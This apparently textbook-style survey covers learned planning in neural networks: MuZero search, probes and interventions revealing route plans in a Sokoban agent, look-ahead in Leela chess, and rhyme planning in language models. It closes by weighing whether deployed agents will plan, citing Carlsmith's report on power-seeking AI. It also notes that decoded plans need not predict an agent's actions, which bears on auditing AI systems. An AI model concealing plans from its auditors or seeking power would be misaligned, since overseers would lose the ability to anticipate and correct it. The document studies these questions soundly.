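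An accurate model is the hardest condition to meet. When Hamrick and colleagues let MuZero run up to 625 simulations per action, far more than in training, its median score fell by 4.7 percentage points, possibly because small errors in the learned model accumulated. With a perfect simulator, extra search raised the median by only about 2 points, so the model wasn't the only limit. Search also depends on how well the network evaluates positions. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), 100 simulations raised one chess network's rating from 1075 to 1186 and another's only from 1467 to 1469, even though the rules of chess are a perfect model. The same number of simulations had added 798 points for Braun's network, which probably guided the search with better evaluations.

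These conditions can conflict, because an agent's habits and its model tend to fail in the same unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and very long searches made the agents worse. A perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but they still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that search has little to guide it when an agent's habits and value estimates don't carry over to a new situation, and that the agent may not need to search when they do.

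## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without a built-in planner

MuZero searches because its designers gave it a search procedure. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a Sokoban agent without giving it a search procedure or a world model, and it solved more puzzles than any other network they tried. Other researchers have since found what look like plans inside such agents, along with much of the mechanism that forms them.

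### The puzzle and the agent

Each Sokoban level in training had four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a push that looks helpful can make the level unsolvable. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a reward at once, but it blocks the player from entering the corridor to move the other box. The player has to notice this before the first push, which is why researchers use Sokoban to test planning.

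Guez and colleagues built their agent from *ConvLSTMs*, a standard type of recurrent layer whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores a set of numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for that square and its neighbours, with the same rule everywhere. Before each move, the agent runs its three layers in sequence three times, and its memory carries over to the next move. The design has no built-in procedure for simulating moves or comparing routes. Ordinary model-free training adjusted the whole network to earn more reward, which came mostly from finishing levels.

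The training set had 900,000 levels, and the experimenters tested the agent on levels outside it. Three of the rival networks had a structure meant to encourage planning:

| Network | Planning structure in the design | Test levels solved after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' agent | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | None | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | None | 92% |
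| I2A | Simulates future steps | 84% |
| LSTM, with memory not laid out as a grid | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Mirrors a search tree | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Mirrors a method for computing values | 56% |

I2A's developers had reported about 90% under different training conditions, which is still below the top three networks in the table.

Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the agent's behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar puzzles, learn from limited data and do better with more time to compute, and their agent did all three. It trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. The performance of a smaller version, with one layer and one round of computation per move, fell by 18.5%. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty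 levels, while the LSTM without a grid didn't improve. These results made planning plausible but didn't establish it, because a network with good heuristics might also do well on new boards.

### Reading plans from the network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looks for plans in the memory of an agent of the same design, trained for 250 million steps. For every square, it asks whether the agent will step onto it later in the episode, and if so from which side. It also asks whether a box will leave the square, and if so in which direction. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. An observer can only know the right answers once the episode is over, so a probe that gets them from the agent's memory earlier is reading a prediction.

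Linear probes predicted the answers to both questions far more accurately from the agent's memory than from the raw board. A probe given the memory for a single square was almost as accurate as one also given the memory for the eight surrounding squares, so the network seems to store its plan for each square in the memory for that square.

When the experimenters drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes developed from one round of computation to the next, and several could grow at once. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two met. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which can greatly reduce the number of routes to consider. If a route is ten steps long and can continue in three ways at each step, searching from one end means considering up to 59,049 routes, while searching five steps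 from each end means considering up to 486 half-routes.

The agent also revised its routes. In one level, it planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box. Within a few rounds, it replaced this with a longer route that worked. In other levels, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in some levels and kept to the old route in others. The agent formed routes even on boards without a player, where it couldn't move anything, although on some of these boards the routes later disappeared.

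Over five waiting steps, or 15 extra rounds of computation, the agent's decoded plans also became better predictions of what it went on to do. The experimenters then built levels around the corridor trap described above, with 80 levels for each corridor length. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. We would expect this if a route has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first push.

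### Making the agent take the long way round

To find out whether the agent used these plans, the experimenters changed them. They designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Rotating and reflecting each design produced 200 levels of each type. As in the earlier intervention test, they altered the agent's memory to rule out the short route and suggest the start of the long one. The agent had to find the rest of the long route itself. The table shows how often it solved the level that way.

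| Layer changed | Agent's path | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' effects on the agent's path varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five probes. Some of them evidently sent the agent the long way by chance. The trained probes redirected it much more reliably, and for box routes the difference between trained and random probes was clearest in the third layer.

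These levels were simple and purpose-built. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on 24,000 positions from difficult standard levels, using an agent they had trained themselves. Their probe for box directions could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they used the probe to change the plan, the agent made the move they had chosen 49% of the time. The changes often failed when the new push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the rate rose to 83%. Changing the planned direction of the agent's own movement worked 7% of the time, or 21% with all three alternatives.

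This seems to conflict with the 90% to 99% success for the agent's path in the purpose-built levels. The agent's planned path probably matters only while it is walking freely, as it was in those levels. When it is pushing a box, the route planned for the box probably determines where the agent goes. The earlier experimenters also suspected that the network mainly plans routes for boxes and then works out the agent's walking to fit them.

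### When the plans appear

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also examines copies of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans were easier to decode tended to gain more from five waiting steps. Both measures improve with training, so this correlation is less direct evidence of a link between plans and performance than the interventions are.

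Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar timetable in their agent. Most of the benefit of waiting appeared within 70 million steps. The benefit grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then plateaued on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They speculate that, on medium levels, the agent was getting better at judging when it needed extra time.

### Walking in circles to gain time

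The agent found a way to get extra time without anyone holding it still. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle, touching no boxes, before it began to push. In their version of the game, each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and finishing a level adds 10. Four extra steps reduce the reward by 0.4, so they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points, ignoring the smaller rewards for individual boxes.

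The experimenters recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. The agent's plans were worse than usual when a circle began. They scored 51 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and false predictions, compared with 68 at similar moments when the agent wasn't circling. The plans then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 when the agent wasn't circling. When the experimenters gave the agent six waiting steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

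The experimenters also trained new agents that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. As that penalty shrank, the agents stood still more and circled less, while the total time they spent on the two stayed roughly the same. This is good evidence that most of the circling was a way to gain time rather than aimless movement.

Benefiting from extra computation doesn't by itself imply planning. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) compared policies trained to choose how many rounds of computation to run before each action, up to eight, with policies that always ran a fixed number. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best fixed policy ran eight rounds, even though the task ends after one answer and leaves no later actions to plan. In two of the paper's robot tasks, a single round was best. The Sokoban agent's pauses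 are evidence of planning mainly because the probes show routes improving during them.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the routes form. Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers per square. A *channel* is one of these numbers read across the whole board, so there are 96 channels. The researchers inspected them all and found 59 that store parts of the plan, which they called *path channels*. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

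The experimenters checked these labels by erasing what selected channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the path channels directly also changed the agent's moves more reliably than using probes did, with success rates of 86% versus 83% for box moves and 53% versus 21% for the agent's own movements. The probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

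The connections between channels build a route in stages:

1. Connections from the board image switch on path channels next to boxes and targets, which gives each route a start or an end.
2. *Plan extension kernels*, which are small grids of weights applied at every square, lengthen these pieces. For example, activity in a "right" channel spreads to the next square on the right. Separate kernels extend routes backward from targets. The kernels for turning are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
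3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, which stops a route from growing through them. The same kernels carry these negative numbers back along the route, erasing the part that led to the dead end so that another route can take its place.
4. Where routes for the same box conflict, the channels for different directions suppress each other and the strongest one wins.

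Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the last stage with a box that had two equally good routes to its target, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, but one was slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active and the network couldn't settle on one.

They also strengthened the plan extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level. They found the same kinds of channel and kernel in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

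### What predicts and what evaluates

The plan extension kernels serve as a partial world model. They encode where a box ends up after a push, and their negative weights rule out impossible pushes. The same weights that construct the plan therefore also model how things move on the board. Nobody has found a separate simulator in the network that produces the next board position.

The strength of activity in the path channels serves as a rough evaluation of routes. Targets make it positive, obstacles make it negative, and the network compares it across conflicting routes to choose between them. Taufeeque and colleagues liken it to a value function but note that it doesn't record a route's length, whereas a value function should rate a longer route lower because every step reduces the reward. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two halves meet sooner. If each half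 grows by one square per round, a route of 6 squares is complete after three rounds and one of 12 after six, by which time the shorter route may already have suppressed the longer one. The experimenters used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

The same research group had been more sceptical in 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search by generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. They had tried and failed to find the value of each plan with a trained probe. They had also found no relation between how long the agent needed to think about a level and how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. The 2025 results suggest that the probe may have failed because the network has no separate number for the value of a whole plan. The mismatch with A* is less surprising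 if the network grows many routes in parallel, since A* examines positions one at a time.

By 2025, the group was calling the agent a learned optimiser. In the slides for their later conference talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues repeat this claim but also use more cautious terms, such as "planning-like capability" and "sort of a value function". The slides also show that when the experimenters removed the negative activity caused by a wall, the agent ignored the wall.

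There is strong evidence that this agent meets two parts of the three-part definition of planning: it forms plans, and they influence its actions. The evidence for the third part, that it evaluates its plans, is weaker. At first, this evidence was mostly examples of abandoned routes. The experiments with the wall and the two conflicting directions add causal evidence, but they are demonstrations on selected levels, and nobody has measured how often the agent rejects a bad plan for the right reason. Still, the agent can drop a route because of where it leads, so it is reasonable to say that it plans.

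Whether the network is a learned optimiser is more debatable. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an optimiser needs an explicitly represented objective, but this network's tendency to connect boxes to targets is spread across its weights. If one target stopped earning reward but looked the same, the frozen network would presumably keep planning routes to it. It can choose a new route when the board changes, but it has no obvious way to plan for a different goal.

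### How far the result extends

The network's design makes this kind of planning unusually easy to learn. Its memory has a place for every square, and its layers apply the same local rule across the board. Sokoban's rules are also local, since a push affects only neighbouring squares, so a network like this can extend a route by passing activity from one square to the next. Boxes and targets also give a route obvious start and end points, which few tasks do. The comparison with the LSTM suggests that the layout matters, because the LSTM also had memory but solved only 74% of the levels and did no better after waiting.

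Other designs have received less attention. The appendices of *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* report signs of planning in two variants of the agent, one with a single layer run nine times per move and one with nine layers run once. They also report them in a ResNet, which has no memory and seems to refine its plan from one layer to the next. The paper's slides call the ResNet evidence preliminary. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that most of their results held for a version with one layer run once per move. They could confirm only that their ResNet represented a plan that influenced its actions.

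The only other game tested was Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase the player. An agent with the same recurrent design seemed to plan only forward in this game, and how far ahead it planned varied. This suggests that training can produce different kinds of planning for different tasks, although both games are played on a grid.

The learned planner has clear limits even in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, with its output stage modified to handle larger boards, solved winding test levels of every size up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however long it waited. Guez and colleagues tested the nine-layer variant on their hardest levels, and it solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A conventional tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% but took ten hours.

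In October 2026, Du and Chung partially checked these findings in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it formed plans, without showing them the published results or letting them use the internet. Over three runs, the research agents recovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed. They did best at decoding plans, less well at changing them, and never discovered that the routes grew from both ends. This is weaker support than an independent replication, because Chung was also an author of the original study and the research agents' training data may have included it. It also leaves open the original study's closing question of whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A more informative test would use an agent whose memory isn't laid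 out like its surroundings, in a task that doesn't mark where a plan should begin and end.

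## Look-ahead in chess and language networks trained by imitation

Language models come closer to meeting those conditions than a Sokoban agent does. Their activations follow the order of the words instead of the layout of a board, and ordinary text rarely marks where a plan should end. Chess networks fall in between, because many of them keep separate activations for each square but have to find the winning line themselves. Researchers have found look-ahead in both language and chess networks, but neither kind learned the way the Sokoban agent did.

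The Sokoban agent learned from reward, whereas the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero learns to predict how often a tree search visits each move. If $N(m)$ of the search's $N$ visits went to move $m$, and the network gives that move a probability of $\pi(m)$, the penalty that training tries to reduce is

$$-\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{N}\,\ln \pi(m)$$

For example, if 720 of 800 visits went to one move, the penalty is smallest when the network gives that move a probability of 90%.

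A language model first learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in text written mostly by people, and developers then usually train it further. People often plan what they write, so both kinds of network learn to copy the products of planning, and looking ahead may simply be a good way to copy them. An agent trained only on reward might not learn to do the same. The experiments are more informative about whether a network can look ahead in a single pass through its layers, and whether its output then follows what it has computed.

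### A square two moves away

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network with search switched off. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version of Leela could not.

In one of these puzzles, White gives up a knight on square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as a separate move. The knight move makes sense only because it leads to the checkmate on h4, so a network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move.

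To test this, the experimenters altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position. This technique, called *activation patching*, shows how much the network's choice depends on what it stores for that square. The experimenters measured the change in the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of 61 less obviously relevant squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

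Leela's network is a transformer, and its *attention heads* copy information from one square to another. One head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

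Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. A "knight head", for example, links squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's landing square. This hid the move's consequences but not the move itself. The intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. A simple probe could identify the third move's landing square from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

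The decoding and intervention results support each other, which makes them strong evidence of look-ahead. But the puzzles were unusually hard to solve by rules of thumb, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The study also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which planning requires. A network that followed only one promising line and then played that line's first move could have produced all of these results.

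### Two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves in a line, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe found the seventh move's square more often in Leela than in a random network, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz places the limit of Leela's look-ahead near that move. The head in layer 12 seems to respond to patterns of captures and landing squares, wherever in the line they occur. It matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, particularly if checkmate follows.

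Cruz also tested whether Leela considers alternative lines, using 609 positions in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the *third* move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the *first* move of the other. This is what we'd expect if Leela rated both first moves by what they led to and then chose between them.

That would count as a comparison of two short plans, but the network might instead recognise two familiar tactical patterns, each involving a square that matters later, and raise the score of each pattern's first move. Damaging one pattern would then make the other move more likely, because the move probabilities have to add up to 1. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. So there is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, but only suggestive evidence that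 it evaluates alternatives by predicting their outcomes.

### Right moves that the network discards

Look-ahead can also work normally without determining the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined the same network one layer at a time with a *logit lens*, which passes a middle layer's activations straight to the output stage to show which move the network would have chosen if the remaining layers had added nothing. Playing strength rises unevenly with depth. Moves taken from layer 5 earned a rating of 993, those from layer 10 earned 1082 and those from layer 13 earned 1670, while the full network reached 2268.

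In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 that met the 2024 study's criteria for difficulty, and the network solved 23,601 other puzzles that met the same criteria. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could clearly continue the winning line after someone else had started it.

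The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3%, the network played a quiet move instead of the correct move. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead tests on these positions and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square was unusually important, the head in layer 12 still passed information back from it, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the network gave the right move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced that to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting the move, but not enough for the network to play it.

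The right move was usually lost very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, it was still in first place after the last set of attention heads, with only the final processing step to come. To find out what changed, the researchers measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that improved features such as the safety of the player's king. For a feature $c$ at layer $\ell$, the measure is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

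where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the feature. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% scores 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, its score is +2. Across real positions, early and middle layers favoured attacking features, while late layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

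The researchers then counteracted this shift by *steering* the network, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. They calculated vectors from ordinary games. The most effective one made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and adding it at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new successes and 129 new failures. Random vectors had much less effect.

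This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play helps to suppress the right move, but the preference may not be the whole cause. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than restore moves that the network had already found. Puzzles tend to reward bold play, so a general push towards attack would help with both kinds. The researchers ran their causal tests on only one network and didn't work out how it implements the preference.

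They did rule out that the network was correctly imitating a search that also preferred the quiet moves. When they ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. In 97% of cases, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was also higher after the right move than after the one it played. The preference for safe play was presumably useful in most training games, but the network also applied it in unusual positions where it did harm.

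A network can therefore compute a good plan without acting on it, so an auditor who decodes a plan from an agent's activations can't assume that the agent will carry it out. Nor can the auditor assume that an agent is unable to work out a solution just because it never uses one. Adding a single vector to Leela turned thousands of failures into successes, and a change in circumstances or further training might have a similar effect on another system.

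### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model developed by Anthropic, writes rhyming verse. The Anthropic researchers expected something like improvisation, with the model choosing each word as it went and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

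To see how the model reached the last word, the researchers trained a second network to approximate the model's internal computation with 30 million *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features in the original model changed the line to one about a "powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because the original comparison with "like" suits a rabbit but not a habit.

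The experimenters also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at different points in the text. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. When they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. After a line about boxes of books, for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

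These interventions show that the model can choose a word several words in advance and lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always choose its rhyme in advance or because their method misses some features. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

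They call this behaviour planning, as do most later studies, but it is look-ahead under the stricter definition used here. Two candidate words were active at once, which may be the start of a comparison, but the experiment didn't show that the model predicted what kind of line each word would produce and chose between them on that basis.

### Smaller models and simpler sentences

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is only forward planning, because the model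 would write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both parts in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose between "a" and "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model consistently succeeded, and the two smallest always wrote "a". On a similar task about "is" and "are", smaller models could do the arithmetic but failed to choose a verb that fit the number after it, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

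In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "an". Removing such features made it less likely to choose "an" correctly. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed at the task but had some of the same features, and making those features five times stronger greatly improved their performance. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", the more common article, which the models could get right by default.

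Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line towards a new rhyme produced that rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, the experimenters removed the last word from the second lines written under steering and from the original second lines, then had the models complete both with the steering still on. The models were equally likely to finish with the new rhyme in either case, whereas if they had been preparing for it, the steered lines should have made it more likely.

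The features inside the models suggest why. The models write most of the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end, features that detect the end of a line direct attention back to the first line, and the model retrieves the sound it has to match. Sometimes the largest model chooses the rhyming word slightly earlier and writes a short phrase that ends with it, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in this model.

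### Information that is present but not used

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report much more widespread planning, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at the end of a couplet's first line, using the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes. In one couplet, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. In all 23 models, the intended rhyme appeared more often than chance, even though the prompt no longer called for a rhyme.

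This seems to contradict the results Maar and colleagues got for Qwen-3, but their test is easier to pass. A line passes if it makes its rhyme even slightly more likely when the first line is deleted. The same line can easily fail Hanna and Ameisen's test, which compares it with a line written for another rhyme while steering pushes the model strongly towards that other rhyme. Maar and colleagues also found a weaker effect in smaller models. In Gemma2 9B, which they examined closely, two attention heads carried most of the information about the rhyme and usually affected the choice of words only towards the end of the line. The studies found that models carry the rhyme forward, but their results differ on how much it shapes the words in between.

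The position of the information also matters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the final word of a couplet from the activations at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The swap had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

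Those two models store information about the rhyme at the line break but get it from somewhere else when they write. Replacing the activations for the last word of the first line did change their rhymes, so they seem to get the rhyme directly from that word. A researcher who used only a probe would have wrongly concluded that all three models used a plan stored at the line break.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tested two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, by adding features for a new rhyming word at each point in a verse. In one verse that stopped just before its last word, adding the features raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%, but only at the final token before the rhyme. In further experiments, the line break had no influence in these models. The effect is therefore on the choice of the next word, and it gives little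 evidence of planning across a line.

| Study | Models | Where an intervention changes the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | At the line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | At the last word of the first line in all of them, and also clearly at the line break in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion parameters | At the last word of the first line, except that the effect moves to the line break in the later layers of Gemma-3-27B |
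| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | At the last token before the rhyme |

Size alone doesn't explain these differences, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't. Jacopin also found no later layer that reversed a model's early choice, even when that choice was wrong, whereas Leela's late layers often discard a correct move. So no general rule lets an observer infer what a network will do from what it represents halfway through its layers.

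### How far ahead these plans reach

The plans in these experiments are short. In the "accountant" task, the model looks one word past the one it is about to write. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break. On ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. Leela's look-ahead seems to end around the seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn.

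Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code, commands and notes during a task that takes several hours. A plan spanning eight tokens would cover about 1/6,000 of that. A program can also crash during the task, or a file can turn out to be missing, and the agent would need to predict such events, compare ways of dealing with them and revise its plan. Writing a couplet requires none of that, because nothing happens between the line break and the rhyme except the model's own writing, so success at it is weak evidence that a model can plan for hours without writing anything down.

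More capable models may look further ahead, since Hanna and Ameisen found that both forward and backward planning improve with size. Training may matter too. A model learning to predict text always sees the correct preceding words, so if it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" instead. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own writing has to continue from its mistake, and Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that this creates more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found that models further trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on planning measures than the original versions, but such training often combines several methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

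These experiments cover only what a network computes in its activations. An agent that writes a chain of thought can plan much further ahead.

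## Will capable agents plan when they are deployed?

Nobody has proved that a capable agent must plan, and a network trained on the results of a search can often act well without running a search itself. The case for expecting deployed agents to plan therefore depends mainly on what developers want agents to do and what they will pay for. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are currently the best test of that case, because they carry out long tasks and write down much of their reasoning.

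### The argument and its weak points

The argument has four premises:

1. Many valuable tasks are long and differ from anything the agent met in training.
2. Stored responses can't cover all of these tasks.
3. An agent that plans can apply what it knows in situations it never trained on.
4. Developers gain by paying for extra computation while the agent is in use.

If all four hold, developers will deploy agents that plan, at least for these tasks.

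Moving a company's records to a new database is an example of a long, unfamiliar task. It may take days, and every company has its own mixture of old programs and undocumented workarounds. But plenty of paid work, such as sorting support requests, is short and repetitive, and the argument doesn't apply to it.

The claim about stored responses is the easiest to doubt. A chess network can choose good moves without search in positions it has never seen, and a long task may consist of short steps that are each familiar. Deleting the old database is usually a safe last step, but it would do damage at a company whose billing program still reads from it. A planner might foresee the damage, but an agent that habitually checks what uses a database before deleting it might also avoid it. The claim therefore holds only for problems that such general habits miss.

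Planning can help with those because it combines separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that the billing program reads from the old database and that invoices go out on the first of the month. It can predict that deleting the database on the 31st will stop the invoices, even if no training example linked the two facts. The prediction depends on the accuracy of what the agent knows, though, and MuZero's learned model helped it very little in unfamiliar mazes.

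The extra computation is worth paying for only when it costs less than the failures it prevents. If deliberation raises the chance of success from 40% to 70% and costs an extra $3, it is worthwhile for any task worth more than $10. A company would pay for it on a $500 software repair but not on a product description worth ten cents.

### Carlsmith's three reasons

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a similar case. He defines *agentic planning* as using a model of the world to form plans that serve some objective, and then carrying them out. This definition is looser than the three-part one used so far, because a system only has to fit it closely enough that we can predict its behaviour as if it fit exactly. MuZero meets the definition, but a language model that writes a business plan on request does so only if it uses the plan to choose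 its own outputs.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the usefulness of planning. Selling a product or running an experiment means bringing about a particular outcome in a complicated setting, often with few chances to learn by trial and error. Even a system that only answers questions might benefit from planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

His next reason is that the techniques available to developers may lead them to build planners. The cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to train one general planner and adapt it to each job, even if some of the jobs don't need planning. Similarly, if the only cheap wood is flammable, manufacturers will make flammable tables, even though their customers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones.

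Finally, planning may arise as a by-product of training. A system trained to predict text might develop internal planning because planning improves its predictions, and its developers might not notice. The Sokoban agent shows that training can produce a planner nobody designed, but the look-ahead researchers have found inside language models covers only a few words.

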